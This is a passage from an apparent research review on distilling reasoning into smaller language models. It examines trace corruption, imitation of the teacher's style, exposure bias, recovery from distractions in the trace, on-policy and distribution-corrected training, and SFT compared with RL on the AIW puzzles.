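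That conclusion is too strong, because a student can still learn correct arithmetic from traces with 70% of their digits corrupted. Suppose the correct next digit is 8. If each digit has a 70% chance of being replaced by a random one, the 8 is left alone 30% of the time and replaced by another 8 about 7% of the time. It therefore appears 37% of the time, while each of the nine wrong digits appears 7% of the time. The student lowers its loss by matching these frequencies, so it still gives 8 the highest probability. When all digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, and the student learns to write random numbers. The real case is messier because the earlier digits in the trace are corrupt too, but learning the content of the traces in this way would explain why the student's score holds up at 70% corruption and collapses at 100%.

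Shuffling doesn't isolate structure either. A shuffled trace uses results before deriving them, so individual steps no longer make sense where they stand.

Some of the smaller differences are probably luck. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and three of them account for 2.5 of the 4.3 points lost to corrupted digits. Removing a fifth of the sentences with words such as "wait" also appeared to do more harm (an average of 62.3) than removing half of them (65.9).

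The best evidence that students can copy form without substance comes from a student trained on traces with 67% of their steps deleted. It used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" 45 times as often as the starting model and wrote nine times as much, but its average score was 53.5, no better than before training.

Guha and colleagues found a similar tolerance for wrong answers in a smaller student, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained on more data. They collected 63,200 answers to mathematics questions and trained the student on 31,600. It averaged 41.6% on eight benchmarks when they picked these at random, 40.0% when they picked from answers that a GPT model had verified, and 41.9% when they used all 63,200. Filtering out wrong answers therefore brought no significant gain. It may have removed useful examples, since a teacher is wrong most often on hard questions. Yu and colleagues also mention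 work in which traces paraphrased by a language model worked better than manually constructed ones, even though the paraphrased traces contained errors.

Wrong reasoning may still harm the student. A trace with a wrong answer can contain thousands of correct tokens and a single mistake, and the training loss gives the mistake no more weight than any other token. Discarding the whole trace also removes its correct steps.

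### What students take over from their teachers

A student could imitate its teacher's reasoning on training problems but revert to its earlier behavior on others. In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested this on three students: R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a newer DeepSeek model with 8 billion parameters, and LIMO-v2, which was trained on a small hand-picked set. They sampled the students' answers to AIME 2024 and GPQA Diamond, then calculated each sentence's probability under the student, its teacher and the model the student started from.

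The comparison sorts sentences into four types. The probabilities below are invented examples.

| Type | Starting model | Teacher | Student | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | The sentence comes mainly from the teacher |
| Student | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | The student kept an old habit |
| Boosted | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | Distillation strengthened a habit both models had |
| Shared | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Distillation changed little |

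Averaged over positions in the trace, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70% of the total. Teacher sentences were most common near the beginning, where many sentences analyse the question and plan the solution. So students reuse their teachers' moves on new problems, as the first step of the hypothesis predicts. If a change in wording triggers the wrong routine, it would probably do so in these early sentences.

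However, the method can't separate form from substance. It could classify "Let me check this with a smaller case" as a teacher sentence whether or not the check that follows is valid. Liu, Yan and colleagues found that teacher sentences were associated with right answers, which suggests that students learn more than the teacher's phrasing. Boosted sentences were more common in wrong answers in the two smaller students, but more common in the later parts of right answers in LIMO-v2. These are correlations, and hard problems might produce both wrong answers and certain kinds of sentence.

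*Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) examines which sentences matter to a model as it reads a trace. Earlier research had found that a few sentences, called thought anchors, strongly influence the rest of the reasoning. Many are plans or doubts, such as "Wait, I made a mistake". To locate the anchors, the researchers used attention heads, the components that let a language model draw on earlier text. They selected only the heads that concentrate on a few earlier sentences and measured how much attention each sentence receives from later parts of the trace.

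The teacher was R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, itself a product of distillation, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. Both models processed the same 128 traces by the teacher, and each model's attention scores gave a ranking of the sentences. On mathematics problems, the correlation between the two rankings rose from 0.70 before distillation to 0.78 after. On general-knowledge questions, it rose from 0.67 to 0.71. The number of sentences that appeared in both models' top five on the mathematics traces grew from about 2.5 to 2.9.

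Most of the agreement therefore existed before the student saw any traces. The increase is consistent with students learning from the teacher which sentences matter, but it comes from one pair of models, and training on other reasoning texts might have had the same effect.

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, correlated the time people took to answer each problem with the length of the models' reasoning. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and everyday causal judgments. The average correlation was 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1, 0.34 for its six distilled students, and 0.53 for six instruction-trained models from the same families as the students. The researchers conclude that the students copy the teacher's verbosity but not its tendency to reason longer on problems that need more work.

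The 0.53 is described as a baseline from before distillation, but that is accurate only for R1-Distill-Llama-70B, the only student DeepSeek built on an instruction-trained model. So the gap between 0.53 and 0.34 could partly reflect differences between the starting models.

Hu and colleagues also report that students lengthen their reasoning by a constant factor of about 2.44, regardless of how hard the problem is. This can't be true of individual problems if the reported correlations are right. The researchers correlate logarithms, and multiplying every length by 2.44 adds the same constant to each logarithm. The correlation with reaction times would therefore stay the same, but the reported correlations differ. The factor comes from a line fitted to averages for six pairs of models, so we can learn little from it about how a student divides its effort between problems.

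The students were also more accurate than the instruction-trained models (90.0% compared with 85.7%). Writing too much on easy problems wastes computing power, but it doesn't necessarily mean that a student failed to understand them.

### Traces that are easier to imitate

Li, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy*, found that the traces students could predict better produced worse students, which suggests that learning to imitate reasoning is not the same as learning to reason. They had two teachers, DeepSeek-R1-0528 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, solve the same set of about 500,000 mathematics problems and used only traces with correct answers. They then trained four models on each teacher's traces and averaged their scores on five mathematics benchmarks.

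| Starting model | Trained on DeepSeek-R1-0528 (%) | Trained on gpt-oss-120b (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.5 | 54.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.5 | 76.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.5 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 62.7 |

The students' loss fell to between 0.2 and 0.3 on the DeepSeek traces but only to about 0.6 on the others. A loss of 0.25 means a typical probability of 0.78 for the teacher's next token, while a loss of 0.6 means a probability of 0.55. The students learned less from DeepSeek's text even though they could predict it much better. Neither training for longer nor tripling the answer length limit closed the gap.

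Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the low loss to the many tokens in DeepSeek's text that are almost certain from the context. The difficult tokens tend to come where the reasoning changes direction, such as "Perhaps" or "Another", and the average loss on these was fairly similar for both teachers. A student's overall loss can therefore be low because it has learned to complete routine phrases.

The two teachers also reason differently. DeepSeek-R1-0528 often jumps to another idea without following up the first, while gpt-oss-120b pursues a line of deduction for longer. Students learned these habits, and those trained on DeepSeek's traces often got stuck in side branches. When the researchers removed the traces that branched most often, scores rose by an average of 3.6 points across the five benchmarks, even though the students trained on fewer examples.

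They also deleted steps at random from both sets of traces. This badly hurt the students trained on gpt-oss-120b's traces but made little difference to those trained on DeepSeek's, which complicates the earlier finding that deleting steps destroys the benefit of distillation. A missing step seems to matter more when later steps build on it, and in a trace full of abandoned ideas, many steps are never used again.

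A student can therefore copy a habit that doesn't help it, which supports the idea that form passes easily from teacher to student. However, "generalization" in this study means solving new contest problems, and a student that gets lost in side branches might do so however a problem is worded.

### From copied form to failures on new wordings

None of these studies reports a student's success rates on several wordings of one problem, so their link to fragility is indirect. They support the first step of the hypothesis, that students readily learn the teacher's moves, but not the claim that a particular cue triggers a particular routine.

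Hu and colleagues' arithmetic task has 84 problems written in digits and 84 in words. The six distilled students averaged 98.2% on the first set and 97.8% on the second. If the two sets contain comparable problems, this suggests that the change of format hardly affected the students. But an average can hide individual problems that a student solves in only one format, and basic arithmetic may be too easy to reveal the weakness.

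The AIW results support the hypothesis more directly. OpenThinker-32B's results on three variations of AIW Friends are consistent with the model adding one to the first number in the text, but difficulty with larger numbers would explain them equally well. The hypothesis also doesn't explain why a student that starts with the wrong routine fails to detect the error and correct it, given how often its traces contain the word "wait".

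The same facts about form also fit a different reading, in which the student already had the necessary skills and the traces only bring them out. On this view, a few thousand examples are enough because the student only has to learn to work at length, check itself and try again, and corrupt digits do limited harm because it already knows how to add.

Li, Cao and colleagues' other experiments fit this view. Training Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 of DeepSeek-R1's traces raised its score on AIME 2024 from 16.7% to 56.7%. LoRA, which leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, did about as well as full training, even though it trained fewer than 5% as many parameters. The boosted sentences and the high agreement on thought anchors before distillation also suggest that much of what looks like the teacher's reasoning was already in the student.

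Distillation must do more for smaller students than bring out existing skills. Guha and colleagues report that Bespoke-Stratos-7B, trained on the same 17,000 traces, scored only 14.3% on AIME 2024, while OpenThinker3-7B, trained on 1.2 million examples from a different teacher, reached 69.0%. If a small set of examples were enough to bring out a 7-billion-parameter model's abilities, so much more data shouldn't have helped so much. A large model may mainly need to learn a way of working, while a small one may also need enough data to learn more mathematics.

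The two readings differ on where the fragility comes from. If students learn routines tied to specific cues from the traces, two models trained on the same traces should tend to fail on the same variations. If the traces instead bring out skills the starting model already had, a student should tend to fail where that model was weak. The second reading is plausible because conventional models such as GPT-4, which were not trained on long reasoning traces, also swung between near-total success and near-total failure on AIW. Both could be true, since distillation might strengthen cue-tied routines that the starting model already had.

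### Training on several versions of a problem at once

If surface cues are to blame, training a student not to rely on them should make it more consistent. Cheng, Dai and Sun (2026), in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation*, tested this by having GPT-4.5 extract the logical structure of each problem and write four versions, set in mathematics, medicine, law and science. GPT-4.5 also wrote the solutions and checked that the versions matched. This produced 39,000 groups of four, and they used 80% for training.

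Ordinary training adjusts each parameter according to the average of the changes that different examples call for. The new method also considers whether the four versions agree. If $\bar g$ is the average change for one parameter and $V$ is the variance between versions, the method replaces $\bar g$ with

$$\bar g \, e^{-\tau V}, \qquad \tau = 0.5$$

Logic shared by all four versions should change a parameter in the same direction, while a cue specific to medicine or law should not. If all four versions give a change of 2, the variance is zero and the full change is applied. If they give 5, −1, 3 and 1, the average is still 2, but the variance is 5 and the change shrinks to 2 × e^(−2.5), or about 0.16.

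The student was LLaMA-2-7B, an older model from Meta, and it wrote traces of at most 512 tokens. The researchers tested it on graduate-level questions (ARB), two sets of logic questions (LogiQA 2.0 and ReClor) and contest mathematics. The ARB and mathematics tests included subjects left out of training, and the LogiQA 2.0 test used types of text that were not in the training data. The ReClor test used the benchmark's official hard questions, which differ in difficulty rather than subject. The new method raised accuracy by 11.8 to 14.3 points over ordinary fine-tuning and by 5.5 to 6.2 points over the best of eight alternative methods.

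The controls show where the gains may have come from. They cover three of the four benchmarks, with accuracy in percent.

| Training | ARB | LogiQA 2.0 | ReClor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 79.4 | 74.8 | 82.1 |
| Four versions, ordinary averaging | 75.1 | 70.4 | 78.4 |
| Groups of unrelated problems | 73.6 | 69.0 | 76.3 |
| One subject only | 65.8 | 61.9 | 70.9 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.1 | 61.2 | 70.3 |

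The second and last rows are hard to reconcile. Cheng and colleagues state that ordinary fine-tuning used all four versions of each problem, which sounds the same as averaging the four without adjustment, yet the scores differ by 8 to 10 points. Ordinary fine-tuning scored almost the same as training on one subject, so its data may in practice have been less varied. If so, most of the reported gain comes from training the student on varied problems, and suppressing conflicting changes adds only about 4 points.

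In the row with unrelated problems, where the four problems in a group had different structures, suppressing disagreements between them did slightly worse than ordinary averaging. The method helped only when the problems shared a structure, as one would expect if it removes reliance on surface features.

Another control counts against the strongest form of the surface-cue hypothesis. When the researchers allowed different versions of the same problem into the training and test data, accuracy rose by about 10 points. The student apparently benefited from having seen the same structure in another subject. If it had learned only subject-specific cues, it couldn't have benefited this way unless the versions also shared numbers or phrases.

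These results need an independent check, because with short traces the 7-billion-parameter student came within 6 to 10 points of its teacher, GPT-4.5, on all four benchmarks, which is remarkable for such an old model. Changing a problem's subject also alters it much more than swapping two numbers or reversing the order of brothers and sisters. Cheng and colleagues report averages over problems, not success rates for each version, so even the improved student might always solve a problem when it is set in a hospital and always fail it when it is set in a court.

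## Why would a small change send a student down a failing path?

A student that starts a reworded puzzle with the wrong routine still has a long reasoning trace in which to catch the mistake. It may not catch it because supervised fine-tuning (SFT) gives it little practice at continuing from its own mistakes.

### The teacher's text in training, the student's own in use

The problem about Omar's rolls shows how exposure bias can cause trouble. If the teacher's trace reads "3 bags have 18, he eats 2, so 16 remain", the student in training predicts "16" with the correct "18" in front of it, even if it would have written 9 there itself. In use, nobody replaces the 9. The student has to continue from "3 bags have 9", a line that its training examples may never contain. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution Corrected Offline Data Distillation for Large Language Models*, describe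 the mismatch as a difference in who wrote the preceding text:

$$y_{<t} \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x)\ \text{ in training}, \qquad y_{<t} \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\ \text{ in use}$$

Here $x$ is the question, $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$, and $p_T$ and $p_\theta$ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to possible texts.

Slips can then add up. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the student has a 2% chance of a slip at each one. If it never recovers from a slip, its chance of reaching the right answer is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If it recovers from half of its slips, the chance rises to 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, and if it recovers from nine in ten, to about 90%. The calculation treats slips as independent, which they probably aren't, but it shows that recovering from more slips can help as much as making fewer.

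Real students do far better than 36% on familiar problems. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solves about 93% of MATH-500. If each solution took 50 steps, that score would allow an unrecovered slip at only about 0.15% of steps. One reason may be that reasoning traces, unlike polished textbook solutions, include the teacher's slips and often its corrections. DeepSeek kept only responses with correct answers, so a trace with a serious slip will usually contain the correction too.

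The students' training data therefore does include recoveries, but from the mistakes of a much stronger model. If the teacher never leaves Alice out of the count, its traces contain no examples of catching that mistake.

### How a new wording could change the first steps

The toy calculation gives every wording the same success rate, so it can't explain the AIW results by itself. The wording also has to affect how likely a serious slip is. Let $s$ be the chance that the student's opening takes a wrong path, $a$ its success rate after a good opening and $r$ its success rate after a bad one. Then

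$$P = (1-s)\,a + s\,r$$

and the success rates on two wordings with the same $a$ and $r$ differ by $(s_2 - s_1)(a - r)$. The difference is large only if the wording strongly affects the opening and the student rarely recovers from a bad one.

In AIW Friends, for instance, a trace could open by listing everyone in the circle, including Alice, or with "Her male friends have the same female friends as she does", which leaves Alice out. Suppose a single token decides between the two, and the second, bad opening has a probability of 0.4 with one wording and 0.6 with another. At the AIW tests' temperature of 0.1, these probabilities become about 0.02 and 0.98, so nearly every sample on a given wording starts the same way. If good openings always lead to the right answer and the student recovers from 5% of bad ones, its success rates are 98% and 7%. If it recovered from 90% of bad openings, the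 rates would be almost 100% and 90%, and the change of wording would matter much less.

At a temperature of 1, the same preferences would give rates of 62% and 43%, a much smaller gap. The AIW pattern held in control runs. If those runs included higher temperatures, the wording must shift the model's preferences more than in this example, or shift several decisions at once.

Researchers could test the explanation by taking the opening of a successful trace, changing its numbers to match the failing version, and letting the student continue from there. If the success rate rose sharply, that would show the student's original opening caused the failures. The experiments below make similar changes to the trace, but they don't change the question's wording.

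### Recovering from a distraction

*Off-Trajectory Reasoning* tests recoverability on questions that a model can solve. It cuts the model's trace at some point and inserts a short phrase signaling a rethink, followed by the first fifth of the model's trace on a different question. The model then continues, and it succeeds only if it drops the foreign topic and returns to the original question. In the paper's illustration, a passage about carbon dating interrupts a model solving the equation $x = \sqrt{11-2x} + 4$, and the model ends up answering that the maximum age is 350 years.

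In a companion test called guidability, the model instead receives help on a problem that it solves at most once in eight attempts on its own. The help is the beginning of a stronger model's trace. On the mathematics problems that were this hard for all ten models in the test, none succeeded more than 9.2% of the time. But when models received such text on problems they could already solve every time, all 15 models in the study got at least 98% right. So a student doesn't fail merely because another model wrote part of the text.

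The next table shows recovery rates, in percent, for nine of the 15 models. The 200 mathematics questions are ones that every model solved in all eight attempts without a distraction.

| Model | Average on five benchmarks | Recovery, all positions | Recovery, distraction at the very start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 59.9 | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 72.1 | 85.6 | 81.5 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54.1 | 81.4 | 65.5 |
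| QwQ-32B | 80.5 | 79.7 | 53.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.6 | 73.5 | 48.5 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 72.3 | 69.8 | 21.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 47.5 | 60.6 | 44.0 |
| AM-Thinking-32B | 82.6 | 33.4 | 16.5 |
| LIMO-32B | 67.3 | 29.3 | 18.0 |

Across all 15 models, the correlation between benchmark average and recovery is only −0.20. It is almost exactly zero without AM-Thinking-32B, the most striking case of a model that scores well on benchmarks but is fragile under distraction. Its makers distilled it on 2.84 million examples and then trained it with reinforcement learning (RL). In its results section, the paper calls recovery "largely orthogonal" to benchmark scores, which fits these numbers better than the abstract's claim that models with stronger benchmark results are "often more fragile" under distraction.

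The distraction did the most harm when it came before the model had written anything. The 15 models recovered from 56% of these early distractions on average, compared with 77% when they had already written a fifth of the trace. The researchers suspect that a model needs to restate the question before it can recover. When they kept the first paragraph of the original trace, average recovery at the start rose to about 85%. But some scores also changed by around 30 points at later positions, where the trace should already have included that paragraph, so something else probably differed between the two runs.

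A new wording would also affect the reasoning at the start, where recovery is weakest. But a long passage about carbon dating is a much cruder disturbance than forgetting to count Alice. OpenThinker3-7B recovered from 86% of the distractions, so it can evidently abandon a bad path in some cases, yet it solved only 7% of AIW Friends. It may be worse at noticing a mistake that looks plausible.

### Can a student inherit poor recovery?

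R1-Distill and LIMO models differ in their starting models, data and training, so the table can't show what causes poor recovery. A controlled experiment in the same paper changed only the teacher. The researchers collected correct traces from AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B, which have similar benchmark scores, and trained separate 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on each set.

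The students of all three teachers did about equally well on MATH-500. But after 300 training steps, the students of AM-Thinking-32B recovered from distractions significantly less often than the others (p ≤ 0.005). Students with 7 billion parameters showed the same gap at every checkpoint. A developer who compared only MATH-500 scores would have had no reason to prefer one teacher.

The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in the teacher's style of reasoning, on the grounds that the training data contained no errors. But they selected traces by their final answers, and a trace can contain a mistake that the teacher then corrects. If AM-Thinking-32B seldom recovers from its mistakes, this filter would discard most of the traces in which it made one, and its students would see few corrections. Counting the corrections in the three training sets would show whether this explains the gap.

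The amount of training data also matters. When the researchers trained 3-billion-parameter students on 600 or 800 demanding examples, recovery differed widely between checkpoints with similar benchmark scores, but it hardly varied with 8,000 or more examples. A developer who picks the checkpoint with the best benchmark average can therefore get good or poor recovery largely by luck.

### Finishing a correct solution

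A new wording might also lead a student to begin its solution in a correct but unfamiliar way. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well small models continue correct reasoning. They supplied the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a verified solution, sampled four continuations at each point and counted how many reached the right answer. They call this prefix recovery, although the supplied reasoning contains no mistakes.

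The researchers classed 500 solutions as robust and 500 as fragile, according to whether the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, already had high or low success on them, and matched the two groups by length. With 25% of the solution supplied, this model finished the robust ones correctly 65.65 percentage points more often than the fragile ones. The gap fell to 48.90 points with half of the solution supplied and 23.35 points with three quarters. A gap was expected because the groups were chosen to differ in this way, but its size shows how much help the small model needed.

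Larger models completed far more of the fragile solutions. The table shows averages over the three points, and its last column is the failure rate on fragile solutions divided by the failure rate on robust ones.

| Model | Robust (%) | Fragile (%) | Gap (points) | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 93.95 | 47.98 | 45.97 | 9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 98.37 | 72.53 | 25.83 | 17 |
| Qwen3-4B | 99.10 | 84.75 | 14.35 | 17 |

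Li, Guo and colleagues read the shrinking gap as a sign that larger students can use reasoning that smaller ones can't. That is reasonable, but the robust solutions had almost no room to improve, and the ratio of failures between the groups grew. The solutions that the smallest model fails on still account for most of the larger models' errors, perhaps because they belong to harder problems. Matching by length doesn't rule that out. The results therefore show that size helps a model finish what it is given, but not that a small change to an easy problem makes it fragile.

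### When models do recover

In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) provide the strongest evidence that a slip early in the trace is not usually fatal. They tested nine open models, including several of DeepSeek's distilled students, on 600 mathematics problems that all nine could solve. They changed the traces at five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and sampled eight continuations each time. The changes included a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, random characters, a paragraph from Wikipedia and the opening of an unrelated trace.

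Most models recovered from changes to the reasoning trace nearly every time. When the trace contained a false rule about multiplying by 9, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B rejected the rule in the next sentence and returned to the problem. Results on science and logic problems were similar. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B did worst in every case. Early changes did more damage than late ones.

Several differences may explain why these models appear more robust than those in *Off-Trajectory Reasoning*. All but one type of intervention altered a single step instead of adding a fifth of a trace, and the earliest interventions came after the model had begun its own reasoning. Von Recum and colleagues also counted a model as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight continuations were right. A model that recovers 80% of the time on every problem would score about 94% by this measure.

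In another experiment, one model continued a second model's trace after an intervention 30% of the way through. The table shows the share of problems on which most continuations were right.

| Who continued the trace | Begun by R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Begun by R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Begun by QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 65.3 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 90.8 | 94.0 | 93.8 |
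| QwQ-32B | 97.1 | 98.4 | 99.3 |

Which model continued the trace mattered far more than which model began it. The 1.5-billion-parameter student did slightly worse on its own traces, whereas each model should have done best on its own if the main difficulty were continuing unfamiliar text. But all three models write in a similar style, so each model's text may not have been very unfamiliar to the others.

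Size seems to help recovery within this group, as it did in the Qwen3 models. But size alone doesn't ensure good recovery when models are trained in different ways. Qwen3-1.7B recovered from almost every distraction, while two 32-billion-parameter models recovered from about a third or fewer.

Only paraphrasing lowered accuracy fairly consistently. A conventional model rewrote the whole trace up to the chosen point, and the researchers checked 100 rewrites by hand against the originals to confirm that the meaning was intact. The paraphrase removed the trace's hesitant style, and the models continued without it. Before any intervention, about 15% of the sentences in a trace expressed doubt. This share rose sharply for a few sentences after most interventions, but fell to about 8% after a paraphrase. Three of DeepSeek's distilled students also wrote traces about 60% shorter after a paraphrase.

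This suggests that recovery depends partly on a habit of checking, which a change of style can switch off. In a test on logic problems, the researchers added "Wait" right after an intervention. When the intervention was an unrelated opening inserted 10% of the way through the trace, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems solved by about 20 points. So the models could often have recovered but didn't start to. Rewording a question might have a similar effect if it led a student into a confident opening, but the study changed only the traces, not the questions.

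### Training students on their own text

If the mismatch is the problem, training a student on text it wrote itself should help. In on-policy distillation, the student writes a solution and the teacher assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at every position. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. After "3 bags have 9", the teacher might give "Wait" a high probability, and training would then make the student more likely to write it. Robert and Qader cite work in which this kind of training helped mainly on attempts that were going wrong, as one would expect if it teaches the student to recover from mistakes.

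It can also do the opposite. In a version that needs less compute, the teacher is a copy of the student that has been shown the solution. Because this teacher already has the solution, it gives low probabilities to words such as "wait" and "maybe", and the student learns to drop them. Robert and Qader report that this lowered the scores of some reasoning models by up to 17% in relative terms. Since expressions of doubt are closely associated with recovery, these students might become worse at recovering from a bad opening.

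RL also trains a model on its own text. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* reports that adding RL to the students of AM-Thinking-32B raised recovery by 15 to 29 points and benchmark scores by only 5 to 8. The added training closed the gap with the other teachers' students. The result fits the mismatch explanation, but RL also rewards right answers directly, so practice on the student's own text may not be the only cause.

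Zhang and colleagues try to reduce the mismatch without any new text from the student. Their method, called DISCORD, multiplies the effect of each of the teacher's tokens by

$$w_t = \frac{p_\theta(y_t)}{p_\theta(y_t) + p_T(y_t)}$$

where both probabilities depend on the question and the teacher's text so far. If student and teacher both give a token 0.9, its weight is 0.5. If the student gives it only 0.1, the weight falls to 0.1. Training thus concentrates on moves that the student might make itself. It still never includes the line "3 bags have 9".

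They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on MATH-500.

| Method | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|
| No training, detailed reasoning instruction | 60.2 |
| Ordinary SFT | 58.0 |
| SFT with DISCORD | 62.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 62.8 |

DISCORD scored within one question of on-policy distillation, which took about 16 times as much computing time. In a separate test, the trained students received partial solutions written by the original, untrained student. With ordinary SFT, the student's predictions moved further from the teacher's as these passages got longer. With DISCORD, the distance stayed about the same, which is direct evidence that the student was less sensitive to student-written text.

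Part of the gain in accuracy may come simply from learning to stop after the answer, which would raise a score without improving recovery. Even on MATH problems that both versions solved, the ordinary SFT student gave several different final answers in 75% of its traces, while the DISCORD student never did.

These results on training methods are averages over different problems and don't compare success rates across wordings of the same problem, so they can't show whether any method makes a student less sensitive to rewording. A researcher could check this by sampling 100 responses to each of the six AIW Friends prompts, for a total of 600 per student.

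## Is distillation the cause, or do models trained with reinforcement learning fail the same way?

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that the training data matter as much as the training method. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, describe a widespread belief that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes a model memorise its training data, while reinforcement learning (RL) teaches it something more general. If that is right, models trained with RL should cope better with rewording than students that imitate a teacher, but the results on the Alice puzzles don't fit this belief well.

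### The experiment behind the slogan

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that accepts text and images, on two tasks. In a card game called GeneralPoints, the model has to make 24 from the values of four cards, using each once. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt states the new rule. With a queen, a 2 and two 3s, a solution is 10 × 3 − 2 × 3 under the training rule and 12 × 2 + 3 − 3 under the new one. In the other task, the model navigates a city. It learns to answer with compass directions such as "north" and then has to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

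The researchers first trained the model with SFT, then continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of compute for each. The table shows percentage scores on the changed tasks. For the task with new direction words, the score is the percentage of individual steps that were correct.

| Change in the test | Before | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
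| New card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| New direction words, text only | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| New direction words, with images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Red cards instead of black | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

More SFT lowered every score and RL raised every score, though RL gained only 3 or 4 points on the card game with new card values. SFT's drop from 80.8% to 1.3% on the navigation task could reflect a failure to follow a new instruction, because a model that keeps writing "north" when the prompt asks for "left" would get nearly every turn wrong even if it knew the way. The AIW variations, by contrast, don't change the instructions.

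The red cards are the closest to what this report calls a variation, because colour doesn't affect the arithmetic. However, Chu and colleagues found that RL also made the model better at recognising the cards in the image, and that more SFT made it worse at this. Part of the difference between RL and SFT therefore comes from image recognition rather than reasoning.

The RL model also practised correcting itself. A program checked each answer, and the model could read the verdict and try again. In separate runs with equal computing budgets, ten rounds of checking raised the score on new card values by 5.99 points, while one round raised it by 0.48. Much of RL's advantage may come from practice at recovering from mistakes.

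The effect of RL also depended on how much SFT came before it. Without any SFT, the model gave long, unstructured answers and RL brought no improvement. After too much SFT, RL could no longer restore performance under the new rule. Ren and colleagues note that the SFT examples contained no long reasoning traces. Reasoning-distilled students learn from traces that include checks and corrections, so their training may have quite different effects.

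### Students and RL models on the Alice puzzles

Nezhurina and colleagues compared students with open models whose developers had used both SFT and RL.

| Model | Starting model | Further training |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on 1,000 traces |
| LIMO-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on about 800 examples |
| OpenThinker-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on 114,000 traces |
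| QwQ-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RL |
| Light-R1-32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT and RL |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | SFT and RL |

They report that success rates on AIW Friends fluctuated equally in both groups. On AIW Plus and Colleague Circles, the three students matched or outperformed DeepSeek-R1, which has about 20 times as many parameters. If RL protected models against small changes, there should have been some sign of it in these results.

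The five models built on Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct make the best comparison because they share a starting model and size, but they differ in their teachers, training questions and amount of training. DeepSeek-R1 also differs from them in size and starting model. The finding of equal fluctuation rests on plots of six success rates per model, which are enough to detect a large difference between the groups but not a modest one.

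OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged above 0.7 over the three problems and were much steadier on Friends and Plus, although both fluctuated on Colleague Circles. OpenAI trained them with RL, but it hasn't published their sizes or training data, so their steadiness could have other causes, such as exposure to similar puzzles. RL can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI also used it to train o1-mini, which stayed well below 20% on most of the six AIW Plus variations, while o1-preview was right nearly every time on all of them.

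Six variations are also too few to show that a model performs consistently across wordings. A model that always fails on one wording in ten and always solves the rest would still have a 53% chance (0.9⁶) of solving all six randomly chosen wordings.

A more basic limit of the comparison is that all three open RL models also went through SFT. If SFT caused the fragility and RL couldn't remove it, as happened with Chu and colleagues' over-trained model, the AIW results would look the same. Separating the effects of SFT and RL would require testing a model trained with RL alone, such as DeepSeek's R1-Zero.

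### One starting model, two kinds of training

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, avoided the problem of mismatched models by training SFT and RL versions of each base model, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, on the same dataset. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B are in percent.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 40.0 | 69.2 | 71.4 |
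| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 30.1 | 76.1 |
| SciQ | 86.9 | 79.4 | 90.7 |
| ARC-Challenge | 41.9 | 37.0 | 42.5 |
| HeadQA | 33.7 | 31.2 | 36.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 28.4 | 26.4 | 32.8 |

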